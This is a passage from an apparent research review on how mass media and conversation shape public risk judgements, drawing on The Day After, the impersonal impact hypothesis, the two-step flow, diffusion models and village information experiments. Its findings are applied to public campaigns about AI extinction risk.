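The conflicting evidence on the perceived likelihood of war is awkward, because that belief is the closest match to what a campaign about AI risk would want to change. Schofield and Pavelchak had no unaffected comparison group, so they could not rule out an existing trend. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) shows that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film aired. Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had also warned in a Sunday magazine with 80 million readers that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the planet. After both warnings, Americans saw nuclear war as no more imminent than before.

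The finding on policy views is much firmer. More than a dozen research reports, with local and national samples and follow-ups from minutes to months after the film, found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear weapons. Part of the reason is that about 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union took part, which left little room for change. The film also showed the consequences of a war without arguing for any way to prevent one, so a supporter of deterrence could watch it and conclude that the country needed more missiles.

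Americans had also lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years by then, and Fiske found that their beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little. Opinions about AI risk are less settled. But probably few people think they can do anything about either danger, so the film's effect on viewers' sense of their own influence may carry over to AI better than its lack of effect on their policy views.

Schofield and Pavelchak describe the reactions they recorded as depressive: people felt more passive about nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. Powell cites a study of American high-school seniors by Diamond and Bachman that separates concern, or frequent worry about nuclear war, from despair, the belief that humanity will probably be annihilated. Concerned students were more interested in politics than others, while despairing students were less interested and more inclined to withdraw.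 Fiske likewise found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else. They stood out because they thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it. A film can make people think about nuclear war often for a few weeks, but *The Day After* seems not to have strengthened their belief that citizens could prevent it, and may have weakened it.

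Some viewers called a telephone number shown on television or contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but the White House, Congress and the newspapers did not receive large numbers of letters or calls.

A popular claim is that the film changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons and so helped bring about arms control. This is possible but hard to establish, because nobody can know what Reagan would have done without seeing it. Overpeck notes that American and Soviet negotiators did not return to talks on nuclear weapons until more than a year after the broadcast. In the three months before the broadcast, the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Either event could have affected Reagan's thinking as much as the film. The film is unlikely to have influenced policy through pressure from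 voters, since their policy views had not changed and the broadcast had, if anything, helped the president. If it did influence policy, it probably did so through its effect on Reagan himself, which surveys of the public could not detect.

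## Danger to society and danger to oneself

*The Day After* left viewers more pessimistic about their own chances of surviving a nuclear war, but some researchers doubt that mass media often change how people judge a danger to themselves. Someone who watches reports of burglaries every evening may decide that burglary is a growing national problem without thinking their own home is at greater risk.

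### The impersonal impact hypothesis

In 1984, Tyler and Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis to explain why studies of the media's influence on risk judgements kept producing conflicting results. Under this hypothesis, which Wu and Li (2017) describe in *Effects of Mass Media Exposure and Social Network Site Involvement*, people judge the danger to society separately from the danger to themselves, so one judgement can change without the other, and media reports mainly change the judgement about society.

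Surveys about crime had already shown this pattern. Around 1980, several researchers found that the time people spent watching programmes about crime and violence was unrelated to their fear of becoming victims, but was related to how much crime they thought there was. If a researcher had asked about only one of these, their conclusion about whether television had an influence would have depended on which one they chose.

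Tyler and Cook tested the hypothesis in three experiments on different topics. They varied the media reports participants received and asked about danger to society and danger to the participants themselves. The reports mainly changed how common or important participants thought a problem was in general, and had much less influence on how they judged their own risk.

One explanation is that news reports describe whole populations. *The Influence of Communication on College Students’ Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* gives the example of a country's total cases and deaths, which help people estimate how common infection is but do not tell them whether they are typical. In simplified form, the reader has to work out:

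own risk = average risk × own risk relative to the average

Suppose a hypothetical viewer thinks burglars break into 4% of homes a year and that their own home is a quarter as likely as average to be burgled, which puts their personal risk at 1%. If news reports raise the viewer's estimate for society to 8%, and the viewer applies the news consistently, the personal estimate rises to 2%. Both estimates have doubled, but the one for society has risen by four percentage points and the personal one by only one. If the viewer decides that the extra burglaries are all happening in other towns, the personal estimate does not rise at all.

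Tyler and Cook allowed for exceptions. Under their differential impact hypothesis, media reports can change personal judgements when people recognise their own situation in the report. Covid-19 may have been such a case, because almost anyone could catch it. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* reports on 1,061 people surveyed twice during the pandemic, who rated how likely they were to be affected on a five-point scale. In the first survey, people who watched no television news averaged 2.71, and the groups who watched some averaged between 3.04 and 3.20. The gap was narrower in the second survey but remained. The news may not have caused the difference, because people who were not worried about the virus had less reason to watch.

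### Whether conversation makes a danger personal

The companion claim is that conversation changes how people judge their own risk. People learn about society from mass media, but they learn from friends and colleagues what happens to people like themselves. People can easily assume that a report on skin cancer rates applies to somebody else, but this is harder when a colleague of the same age who takes similar holidays describes having a melanoma removed.

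In *Communication and health beliefs*, Morton and Duck (2001) found that media coverage of skin cancer had more to do with how people judged the risk to others, while judgements of their own risk were more strongly correlated with conversation. The link between media coverage and risk judgements depended on how much people relied on the media for information, and for personal risk, conversation partly explained this pattern. Some people may therefore come to see a danger as a risk to themselves because they talk about what they have read.

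Other studies had different results. According to Wu and Li, a 1993 study by Coleman found that conversation predicted judgements of health risks to society but not of personal risk, which is the reverse of the companion claim. Mazur and Hall studied radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes, and found that both conversation and media exposure were related to judgements of risk to society.

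This half of the theory also rests mostly on correlations, so worry may have led to the conversations instead of the other way round. *From Health Campaign to Interpersonal Communication*, which concerns a Chinese health campaign, treats perceived risk as a cause of conversation. Earlier research on safer-sex campaigns, which it cites, found that women who saw more risk in unsafe sex were more inclined to discuss it with friends or partners.

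The theory's claim about media reports is better supported than its claim about conversation. Tyler and Cook controlled which reports people received, whereas Coleman's study and Morton and Duck's study asked people about conversations they had chosen to have. An experiment that varies only the media report cannot test the effect of conversation, because participants still decide for themselves whether to talk about the report afterwards. Researchers would need to choose at random who has a conversation, then ask participants about both kinds of danger.

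### Haze in China and climate change in the United States

Haze had covered Chinese cities for decades, but the public paid it little attention until 2006, when the media gave it that name and began to cover it regularly. Wu and Li surveyed 345 internet users about haze. They recruited participants through a link sent to social network users, and 73% were between 18 and 25, so the sample does not represent the Chinese public.

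Participants reported how often they followed news about haze in the mass media, including newspapers' and broadcasters' own accounts on social networks. Wu and Li measured conversation by how often participants reported talking about haze on social networks, paying attention to it there, and posting or passing on messages about it. Exposure and risk ratings both ran from 1 to 5. The table gives regression coefficients, which show how many points higher a person's risk rating tends to be when one kind of exposure is one point higher and the other is held constant.

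| Exposure | Danger to society | Danger to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Social networks | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Wu and Li found that the coefficient for mass media was slightly larger for danger to oneself than for danger to society. The impersonal impact hypothesis implies the opposite, so they conclude that their results do not confirm it. They suggest that vivid coverage and the online discussion around it help people see how a danger could affect them personally.

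Their questions may also have produced this result. To measure personal risk, they asked people whether haze would damage their health if they lived in an affected place. A person in a city with clean air could agree completely without feeling in any danger. The answers may reflect what people believe about haze in general, which is the kind of belief the media would be expected to change. Ratings of the danger to society also averaged 4.44 out of 5, so there was little room for heavy news readers to give higher ratings than everyone else.

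Wu and Li also report that involvement in social networks was more strongly related to risk judgements than media exposure was. This is weak evidence for the role of conversation, because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (z = 1.76, when a two-sided test requires 1.96), and one of the four activities in the measure, paying attention to haze on social networks, requires no conversation.

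The survey provides weak support for the differential impact hypothesis. Media exposure was more closely related to personal risk judgements among people who lived in more polluted provinces or were in worse health. The corresponding estimate for danger to society was almost as large (0.06 compared with 0.08) but not statistically significant. Wu and Li say the finding needs further checking.

Wang (2018), in *The role of personal experience and media exposure*, surveyed 572 American consumers about global warming and found a different problem for the hypothesis. Neither news exposure nor exposure to climate and science media predicted how dangerous people thought warming was for others. Personal experience predicted their judgements of danger both to others and to themselves, though under the hypothesis it should mainly affect judgements of personal danger. News exposure may not have predicted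 judgements of danger to others because most Americans had heard about global warming for decades, so more news told them little that was new. The same amount of news might make more difference for a newer danger.

The surveys also suggest that the two judgements have different consequences. In China, people who saw haze as a danger to themselves were more willing to wear masks, install air purifiers and stay indoors (a coefficient of 0.46). Once Wu and Li controlled for this, seeing haze as a danger to society made almost no difference (0.05). In Wang's survey, perceived danger to others predicted support for climate policy, but perceived danger to oneself did not. A campaign to sell masks should therefore make the danger feel personal, while a campaign for regulation may not need to.

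### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, is closer to an emerging risk than haze or sunburn because few people can observe its dangers for themselves. *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology* (Ho, Scheufele and Corley, 2011) compared the American public with experts. The public saw greater risks and smaller benefits, and was less willing to support federal funding. Experts judged the risks partly by how much they trusted scientists, while the public relied on religious beliefs. Use of science media helped shape how both groups saw the benefits.

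*Making sense of policy choices* reports a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults. People who used more mass media and thought more about science news were more supportive of funding, but people with more factual knowledge were not. The review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* also finds that knowledge usually has only a limited influence on attitudes to emerging technologies, though some studies find a relationship. Similarly, voters in Kalla and Broockman's advertising trial remembered a fact but mostly kept their opinions.

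Thinking about the news may matter when comparing the effects of media and conversation. In *Factors influencing public risk-benefit considerations of nanotechnology*, Ho and colleagues treat this kind of thinking, which they call elaborative processing, as an influence separate from mass media and conversation. But surveys cannot show whether conversation changes views mainly by prompting people to think about the news, and people who already liked the technology may have read more about it.

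Media use was associated with approval of nanotechnology, but with concern in the haze survey. Whether more coverage of a new technology makes people more worried probably depends on its content. People who read a lot of AI news could see as much about new medicines as about loss of control.

### A danger that falls on everyone

We can only infer how the distinction applies to AI risk, because the hypothesis grew out of dangers such as crime and disease, which harm some people and spare others. A careful driver can believe that road accidents are a serious national problem and still reasonably expect to avoid them. The same reasoning doesn't work for human extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time, so the second factor in the formula for own risk is 1.

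A person who sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next 20 years should see at least about a 5% chance of being killed by AI in that period, leaving aside the chance of dying of something else first. If a documentary raises their estimate of extinction to 8%, their estimate of being killed should rise too. For people who reason this way, a message that changes their view of the danger to society also changes their view of the danger to themselves, so conversation has no special advantage over mass media in making the danger personal.

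But many people probably do not reason like this. Kirby-Straker (2014), in *Scene Matters*, notes that people tend to see environmental risks as threats to nature or to distant others, even though these risks also threaten human health. People could see extinction the same way, as something that happens to "humanity" or in a century they will not live to see. Conversation might help them connect the risk to their own lives, since one person can ask another how old their children will be in 2045.

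Viewers of a film about extinction already know that extinction would kill them, but whether it will happen is uncertain. The evidence conflicts on the equivalent question for *The Day After*, which is whether the film changed how likely viewers thought a nuclear war was.

The distinction between danger to society and danger to oneself still applies to narrower harms. A plumber may agree that AI threatens many people's jobs but feel secure in their own, while a translator may feel at risk. The distinction could also apply to a loss of human control if some people expected to survive it, perhaps because they live far from any city.

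A broadcast may still succeed even if it leaves people feeling personally safe. Nothing like a mask can protect an individual from AI extinction, so people can reduce the danger mainly by supporting policies or putting pressure on companies and governments. If Wang's finding carries over to AI, support for such policies depends on how dangerous people think AI is for society, the judgement that media reports changed in Tyler and Cook's experiments. But Wang's finding is a correlation from one survey about another subject, and agreeing with a policy in a survey takes much less effort than writing to a legislator. People may need to feel that they or their families are in danger before they make that effort.

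Researchers could test whether people judge danger to society separately from danger to themselves by asking them to estimate both risks up to the same date. Some respondents might put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 10%, but their own chance of being killed by AI by then at 1%. If they otherwise expect to be alive in 2050, they have not applied the first estimate to themselves.

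## The two-step flow of communication

Mass media and conversation can also work in sequence. For example, someone might read a magazine article about a new danger and describe it at lunch to colleagues who would not have read it. According to the two-step flow hypothesis, media reach most people this way, through better-informed acquaintances called opinion leaders, whom others turn to for views on a subject. If the hypothesis is right, much of mass media's influence depends on conversation, and an experiment that shows a message to people who can't discuss it misses that part of the influence.

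### From Erie County to Decatur

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters made up their minds during the 1940 presidential campaign. They interviewed a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, about once a month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that few people switched sides and that people mentioned political discussions more often than radio or print.

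Lazarsfeld and his colleagues identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on a political question. The people who said yes also followed the campaign more closely on the radio and in print. Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice* that this raised the suspicion that everyday opinion leaders knew more about the media's political messages than the people they influenced, and that this suspicion led Lazarsfeld to the two-step flow.

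But the researchers had not observed anyone passing on a message. They had sampled separate individuals and had not interviewed the people the opinion leaders said they had advised. They knew that people who gave advice also used more media, and they inferred that the advice came from the media. The data would have looked the same if opinion leaders had mostly talked to one another, or had given advice unrelated to anything they had read.

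Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to trace these links in Decatur, Illinois, where interviewers questioned women in June and August 1945. *Personal Influence* (1955) covers the women's decisions about groceries, clothes, films and public affairs. If a woman had recently changed her mind about a public issue, the interviewers asked who had influenced her and then tried to interview that person. They also asked whether she knew anyone who kept up with the news and could be trusted to explain what was really going on.

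This method linked pairs of people, but it still relied on their memories and did not follow a particular news item from a newspaper to an opinion leader and then to a follower. Coleman, Katz and Menzel later mapped the ties among doctors and examined how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread through those ties. In his 1957 review of this research, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz concluded that successive studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it. But none of these studies randomly assigned conversations. Two doctors who are friends may start prescribing the same drug because one persuaded the other, or because the same salesman visited both.

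### Criticisms and replies

Much news reaches people without a relay, and some of the evidence for this comes from Decatur itself. Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, a long critique of *Personal Influence*, points out that 58% of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman could remember. When interviewers tracked down the other person in a reported conversation, that person often did not confirm it:

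| Subject | People named as having influenced someone who confirmed it | People named as having been influenced who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 71% | 57% |
| Fashion | 61% | 56% |
| Public affairs | 37% | 38% |

Gitlin argues that these figures fit the older idea that the media influence the public directly, at least in politics. They do weaken the claim that most political influence passes through opinion leaders. But people forget conversations, and someone who mentions the news at dinner may not see it as an attempt to influence anyone. The other 42% of the changes did involve a remembered contact, which is too large a share to treat conversation as unimportant.

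In *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, a 1987 lecture, Katz replied partly by accepting changes to the hypothesis. He reported that researchers had amended it "in a dozen ways", for example to emphasise influence more than information. People might learn of an event from the radio but decide what to make of it by talking to friends. This version is more plausible, and it fits the finding that television advertisements can teach people a fact without changing their opinions. It is also weaker, because it allows that the media can reach everyone else without opinion leaders.

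Recent survey results fit the amended version. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that when a big story breaks, 36% of American adults first turn to their preferred news organisation for more information and only 5% turn to friends, family or acquaintances. But in the same December 2025 survey, 72% said they often or sometimes got local news from people such as family, friends and neighbours, according to Pew's *Local News Fact Sheet*. People may rely on acquaintances more for news about things their acquaintances can see for themselves, such as a burst water main, than for news about AI research.

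The case for direct influence is especially strong when an issue is new. Gitlin quotes Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who became head of research at CBS Television. Klapper thought that media were very effective at creating opinions on new issues, because people had no existing opinion to defend, their friends had none either, and opinion leaders were "not yet ready to lead". His example was Fidel Castro. Probably fewer than 2% of Americans had heard of Castro a few months before the Cuban revolution succeeded, but a year later most knew a great deal about him and held similar opinions, which they could hardly have got from anywhere but the media.

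This was an illustration rather than a study, but the reasoning applies to any emerging risk. Someone who hears about AI extinction risk on the news may have no friend who has thought about it. The media would then have more influence at first, and conversation would become important later, once some people knew enough for others to ask them.

Another criticism is that people do not divide neatly into leaders and followers. In Decatur, a woman whom others consulted about fashion was not necessarily someone they consulted about politics. Leaders and followers also both get their views from a mixture of media and conversation, and the chain often has more than two steps. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) cites a study by Brown and Reingen in which 90% of recommendation chains went beyond one step and 38% involved at least four people.

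Researchers also disagree on how influential someone must be to count as an opinion leader. Early studies counted anyone who directly influenced more than three or four people, while some market researchers put the number as high as 14. Others take the top 10% or 32% of scores on a questionnaire. Katz accepted much of this criticism, noting that later versions of the hypothesis emphasised conversation between equals and multiple steps. A campaign about AI risk would need to find out whom people ask about AI in particular, rather than work from a general list of respected people. That person might be a nephew who writes software, not the local mayor.

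Gitlin's most serious charge is that the research was designed to find only short-term changes. The interviewers in Decatur asked women whether they had recently changed their minds, and the analysis treated those who had not as uninfluenced. But years of news coverage might have kept an opinion in place, or kept an issue from occurring to anyone. Gitlin compares opinion leaders to streets in a flood, which carry the water but do not cause the drownings. The interviews also took place before most Americans had television.

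Katz replied that opinion leaders interpret news and decide what to pass on, rather than merely relaying it. He also argued that the critics, not Lazarsfeld's group, had equated communications research with short-term effects. Gitlin's own quotations from *Personal Influence* support this, since Katz and Lazarsfeld warned there several times, mostly in footnotes, that the media's longer-term influence might be much greater than anything they had measured.

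Given those warnings, the authors cannot fairly be called careless, but the evidence is still missing. Randomised trials that compare a conversation with an advertisement over a few weeks have the same limitation. They can show which changes more minds in that time, but not how far decades of films about robots have shaped what people think when somebody mentions AI risk. Katz conceded that it would be hard to test whether opinions would have changed faster without the media.

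By the 2000s, some researchers thought technology had removed the relay through opinion leaders. Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argue that organisations can now aim tailored messages directly at individuals, and that opinion leaders are less likely to lead because they tend to reinforce existing opinions instead of giving people a new way to see an issue. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) add that the original findings came from a society in which people were closely connected through parties, churches, unions and service organisations.

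Targeting lets a campaign reach people without an intermediary, but it does not necessarily persuade them. In the Meta trial, for example, removing political advertisements from people's feeds did not measurably change their opinions of the candidates. The decline of local organisations is a better argument against the two-step flow. If people belong to fewer groups, they may have fewer acquaintances outside their family whose judgement they know.

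### Podcasters and online news personalities

Some researchers think opinion leaders have moved online. In 45 of the 48 markets covered by the 2026 Digital News Report, more people now watch online news videos than broadcast television news (Nielsen, *2026 Digital News Report out*, 2026). Across the whole survey, 27% of people get information each week from news creators, meaning individuals or small groups who publish mainly through social and video networks. People widely find these creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional news media, but often less trustworthy and less impartial (Reuters Institute, *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world*, 2026).

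In the United States, 21% of adults regularly got news from influencers in August 2025, the same share as a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet*. The share was 38% among people under 30 and 8% among those aged 65 or over. Of all regular users, 54% said a major reason was that influencers helped them understand current events, which is close to the role of an opinion leader. But only 23% gave a feeling of connection as a major reason, and 69% mostly came across the news by chance, whereas people usually consult an opinion leader on purpose.

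The best experimental evidence comes from the trial in which Chmel and colleagues paid young Americans to follow progressive-minded video creators before the 2024 election. They describe these creators as modern opinion leaders and attribute their influence partly to parasocial relationships, in which a follower feels close to a creator who does not know them. The creators had the greatest effect on followers who felt most connected to them, though people who already liked a creator's message may also have felt connected more easily.

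Some participants instead received similar messages by email and text. These messages generally had smaller effects, but the people with quizzes to pass had more reason to pay attention, so this does not prove that the relationship caused the difference. In January 2025, followers of the progressive-minded creators were still about 10 percentage points more likely to direct a donation to a liberal cause rather than a conservative one. The researchers found no effect on turnout, protests or other political participation.

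Podcasters may have more influence than these creators or less. Most of the creators in the trial published no more than 20 minutes of video a week, while a podcaster can discuss one subject with a guest for hours. Joe Rogan's interview with Donald Trump drew more than 50 million views on YouTube in ten days before the election, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds.

Probably none of these people are opinion leaders in the original sense, either. Watts and Dodds exclude media personalities such as Oprah Winfrey and say that a blogger with a large following is more like a newspaper columnist than a trusted friend. PolCommTech's *The Two-Step Flow and Opinion Leaders with Nick Switalski* describes how Dubois and Gaffney similarly distinguish popular accounts from people with local influence, whom they consider closer to what Katz and Lazarsfeld meant.

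A podcaster who spends three hours on AI risk is broadcasting, even if listeners feel as though they are sitting in on a conversation, because hardly any of them can object and get an answer. The trial with creators is therefore evidence that a trusted broadcaster can change opinions. It did not measure the second step, in which a listener explains the episode to a friend.

### When word of mouth overtakes broadcasting

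A model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new products shows how the two channels could combine. Let F be the share of people who have already adopted the product. Among everyone else, the rate of adoption is p + qF, where p stands for outside influence such as advertising and q for imitation of people who have adopted. The share of adopters then grows at the rate:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

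The factor 1 − F is included because only people who have not yet adopted can adopt. At the start F is zero, so all adoption comes from advertising. If p were also zero, nobody would ever adopt, however strong the effect of word of mouth. Word of mouth overtakes advertising when qF exceeds p, or equivalently when F exceeds p/q.

Suppose a belief about a new risk spreads in the same way. In this invented example, broadcasting convinces 1% of the unconvinced each month (p = 0.01), and word of mouth is either weak (q = 0.05) or strong (q = 0.20).

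| Time since start | Share convinced, broadcasting only | Share convinced, weak word of mouth | Share convinced, strong word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11% | 15% | 35% |
| 24 months | 21% | 35% | 88% |
| 36 months | 30% | 56% | 99% |

With weak word of mouth, conversation starts to persuade people faster than broadcasting does once 20% of people are convinced (0.01 ÷ 0.05), after about 15 months. With strong word of mouth, this happens at 5%, after three and a half months. By the time everybody is convinced, broadcasting has directly persuaded 36% of people in the first case and 15% in the second. Researchers who measured only the first few months of the first case would find that broadcasting had persuaded most of the people convinced by then, even though conversation eventually persuades more.

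Watts and Dodds point out that an S-shaped adoption curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows, is not evidence for opinion leaders, because Bass's model can produce one even though everybody in it is equally influential. Some writers have taken the curve as a sign that opinion leaders adopt first and then persuade everyone else.

Beliefs may spread differently from products. Neighbours can see a new car in the drive, but someone can worry about AI for years without mentioning it. People who think the worry is silly can spread their view too, and a message can change as people pass it on. Friends also tend to hold similar views, so a belief may spread quickly through one group and never reach another.

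The largest difference is probably that people in Bass's model never change back. Suppose instead that 10% of convinced people lapse each month, which gives the belief a half-life of about seven months, and that they can be convinced again:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − 0.10F

Even with continuous broadcasting, the convinced share now levels off at about 15% with weak word of mouth and 54% with strong. If the broadcasts stop after the belief has gained a following, it dies out with weak word of mouth but settles at 50% with strong. A convinced person stays convinced for ten months on average. While nearly everyone else is unconvinced, that person persuades 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 others if word of mouth is weak and 0.20 × 10 = 2 if it is strong. Conversation can therefore sustain a belief after a campaign ends, but only if people persuade others faster than they lapse.

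### Influential people and easily influenced people

Bass's model treats everyone alike, so it cannot show whether a campaign should look for especially influential people. Watts and Dodds examined this with computer simulations of 10,000 people connected at random. One person adopts a new opinion, and each of the others follows once the share of people influencing them who have adopted it reaches a threshold. In the main version, the average threshold was 18%. At that threshold, one adopter is enough to sway someone influenced by five people (20%), but someone influenced by six needs two, because one is only 17%.

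In Watts and Dodds's model, well-connected people are harder to convince, though they can convince more people afterwards. Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the 10% who influence the most others, and compared the chains of adoption, or cascades, started by influentials and average people. When people influenced three others on average, an influential directly influenced about six, but started cascades barely larger than an average person's.

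The network as a whole mattered more than the person who started a cascade. If people had too few contacts, an opinion could not spread far. If they had too many, one convinced friend was too small a share of their contacts to change their minds. Between these extremes, almost anyone could start a large cascade if the network had enough interconnected people who would adopt an opinion after a single contact did. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends more on the wind and the dryness of the wood than on the spark.

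They then changed the assumptions to give influentials a better chance:

- Influence was much more unequal, and the single most influential person influenced about 40 times as many others as average. Influentials as a group directly influenced only about six times as many as average. They could start cascades more than ten times the average size, but only when conditions barely allowed large cascades at all. Cascades in these networks were generally less successful.
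- People belonged to groups, as they do in families and workplaces. This made influentials less important, and under some conditions they started smaller cascades than average people, because their contacts were also influential and hard to convince.
- Each contact with a convinced person had the same chance of success, as when a disease spreads. Well-connected people were now easier to convince, but the cascades they started were still less than proportionally larger.

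These results come from models, and Watts and Dodds do not claim to have shown that influential people are unimportant in real life. Evidence about which rule people follow is limited. Watts and Dodds cite Young, who found that only threshold rules could account for how hybrid corn spread among American farmers in the 1940s. But those farmers risked a harvest, while someone who comes to believe that AI is dangerous risks much less, perhaps some ridicule.

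The simulations also start with one person, whereas a broadcast can convince thousands of people in different places. Many of them will be surrounded by unconvinced friends, and if belief in a risk follows a threshold rule, they will persuade none of those friends. A campaign might then do better to concentrate on a few workplaces or congregations, so that people hear the same concern from several colleagues or friends. People who adopt a belief after hearing it from one friend are the most useful to such a campaign, but another friend may talk them out of it just as easily. The threshold simulations leave out this possibility because nobody in them ever changes back.

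## What happens to a message when people pass it on

Watts and Dodds's simulations assume that an opinion stays the same as it moves from one person to the next. In practice, listeners argue back, speakers forget much of what they read, and many people never raise the subject. Researchers have run experiments on who persuades whom, what makes people start talking, and how a message changes as people pass it on.

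### Who takes part in the conversation

In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2018) tested whether partisan television can influence people who don't watch it. They showed some participants a partisan programme and then had them discuss the subject in small groups with people who hadn't seen it. When everyone in a group supported the same party, the people who hadn't watched also moved towards the programme's position. This did not happen in groups that mixed Democrats and Republicans. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can therefore miss some of television's influence, as it would have with *The Day After*.

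In an earlier experiment, *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Nelson found that conversation can also cancel the media's influence. They gave each participant one of two news articles about limits on campaign finance, one emphasising free speech and the other the power of special interests. Readers' opinions followed the emphasis, or frame, of their article. Some participants then discussed the issue in groups. Discussion did not change the frame's effect when everyone in the group had read the same article, but eliminated it when the group included readers of both.

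The results of the two experiments are consistent if conversation mainly exposes people to points they have not yet heard. Someone who watches a partisan programme can pass on new arguments to friends in the same party, who are ready to accept them. Two people who have read the same article have little to add to each other's views, but if they have read different articles, each hears points their own left out.

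A warning about a new risk might therefore spread easily at first, when hardly anyone knows a counterargument. As Democrats and Republicans come to disagree about AI, conversation could increase the influence of a documentary about its dangers in some circles and reduce it in others. But the researchers assembled these discussion groups, whereas people usually choose whom to talk to.

### Telling everyone or telling a few people

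An organisation can spread information by broadcasting it to everyone or by seeding it, which means telling a few people and relying on them to pass it on. *When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods during India's demonetisation. On 8 November 2016, the government announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86% of the currency by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People had until 30 December to deposit their old notes, and the government changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. Nearly all villagers knew which notes were being withdrawn, but a quarter wrongly thought banks would still exchange them over the counter, and 15% wrongly thought the 10-rupee coin was being withdrawn too.

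The researchers handed out pamphlets of official rules in 225 villages in the state of Odisha. Every household received one in the "broadcast" villages, but only five did in the "seeding" villages, chosen because neighbours had named them as good at explaining and spreading news. The researchers also varied whether a village had common knowledge of who had been informed, meaning that everyone knew who had been informed and knew that the others knew it too. In broadcast villages with common knowledge, each pamphlet carried a note that all the other households had the same one. In seeding villages with common knowledge, every household received a notice naming the five.

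Three days later, the researchers asked villagers how many people they had talked to about demonetisation and tested their knowledge of the rules. They also offered villagers a choice between an old 500-rupee note, which they could still deposit, and a promise of 200 rupees in cash or lentils a few days later. Choosing the old note suggested that someone understood the rules. The table shows the reported differences as an index, with villages seeded without common knowledge set at 100.

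| Who received the pamphlet | Common knowledge | Conversations | Knowledge | Chose the old note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five households | Yes | 203 | 106 | 181 |
| Every household | No | 213 | 105 | 214 |
| Every household | Yes | 79 | 101–102 | 111 |

Making it common knowledge who had the pamphlet doubled the number of conversations when five households had it, but cut the number by 63% when every household did. Publicly informing five households led to about as much knowledge as quietly informing every household.

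Banerjee and colleagues think fear of looking ignorant explains the reversal. If everyone knows that every household has the pamphlet, anyone who asks a question reveals that they didn't read or understand it. If only five named households have it, it is natural for the others to ask. If every household has it but nobody knows that, people can ask questions without revealing that they already have it.

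Interviews with 102 villagers in another state, Karnataka, support this account. 80% said that someone who still asked about the policy in December would seem unintelligent, and 85% said they had held back questions for fear of being judged. When the pamphlet had only two facts, common knowledge of a broadcast reduced the number of conversations by 1.4 per person. The reduction appeared to be smaller with 24 facts, as the theory predicts, because 24 facts are less embarrassing to misunderstand, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.07).

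Households that received the same pamphlet without hearing that everyone else had received one had the most conversations. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that people with a pamphlet have less need to ask.

The researchers planned and ran the trial in under a month, and the field team went to the wrong hamlet in 16 villages. Several of the main differences are barely statistically significant, and the fall in knowledge when common knowledge was added to a broadcast is not significant. *Eco3S* (2026) reproduced the direction of the results with simulated villagers, but under seeding, common knowledge increased conversations by 774% in the simulation and 103% in the field, so the simulation adds little support.

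The pamphlets also covered rules with right answers, at a time when a mistake could cost a villager several days' wages. Misunderstanding AI risk doesn't cost people money right away, so they have less reason to ask about it, and even mild embarrassment might stop them. Someone who has seen dozens of headlines about AI may feel it is too late to ask what "losing control" of it would mean. A campaign might get more people talking by briefing a few employees in a workplace and telling their colleagues whom to ask.

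The choice of those few people could matter too. Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which informing villagers whom others named as good gossips reached three times as many people as informing prominent or randomly chosen villagers. But this advantage may not be reliable. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014) measured how far news travelled by counting the telephone calls it prompted. In one village, a person given the news made a poster, so the news there did not spread only by word of mouth. With that village included, the villages where researchers sought out gossips produced 2.3 more calls than the comparison average of 9.5, a difference smaller than its standard error of 3.1. Informing village elders did no better than the comparison.

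### Conversations that health campaigns prompt

Health campaigns offer a larger body of evidence on whether a broadcast works better when people talk about it. In a meta-analysis, Jeong and Bae (2018) statistically combined the results of 28 studies with 138,898 participants. Conversations prompted by a campaign were associated with higher odds of the intended outcomes (odds ratio 1.28).

The odds of following a campaign's advice are the number of people who follow it divided by the number who don't. If 50% of people who never discuss the campaign follow its advice, their odds are 1. With an odds ratio of 1.28, the odds for people who do discuss it would be 1.28, or 56%. If only 20% would otherwise follow the advice, the share rises to 24%. A standard conversion, d = ln(1.28) × √3/π, gives a standardised effect of about 0.14.

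The association varied with the health topic, the outcome and who people talked to. It may also overstate what the conversations caused, because people who already plan to follow a campaign's advice have more reason to talk about it. Some of these conversations might also have happened without any campaign. To show that a campaign works through conversation, researchers must show that the campaign made people talk and that talking changed the outcome. Few studies have tested both steps.

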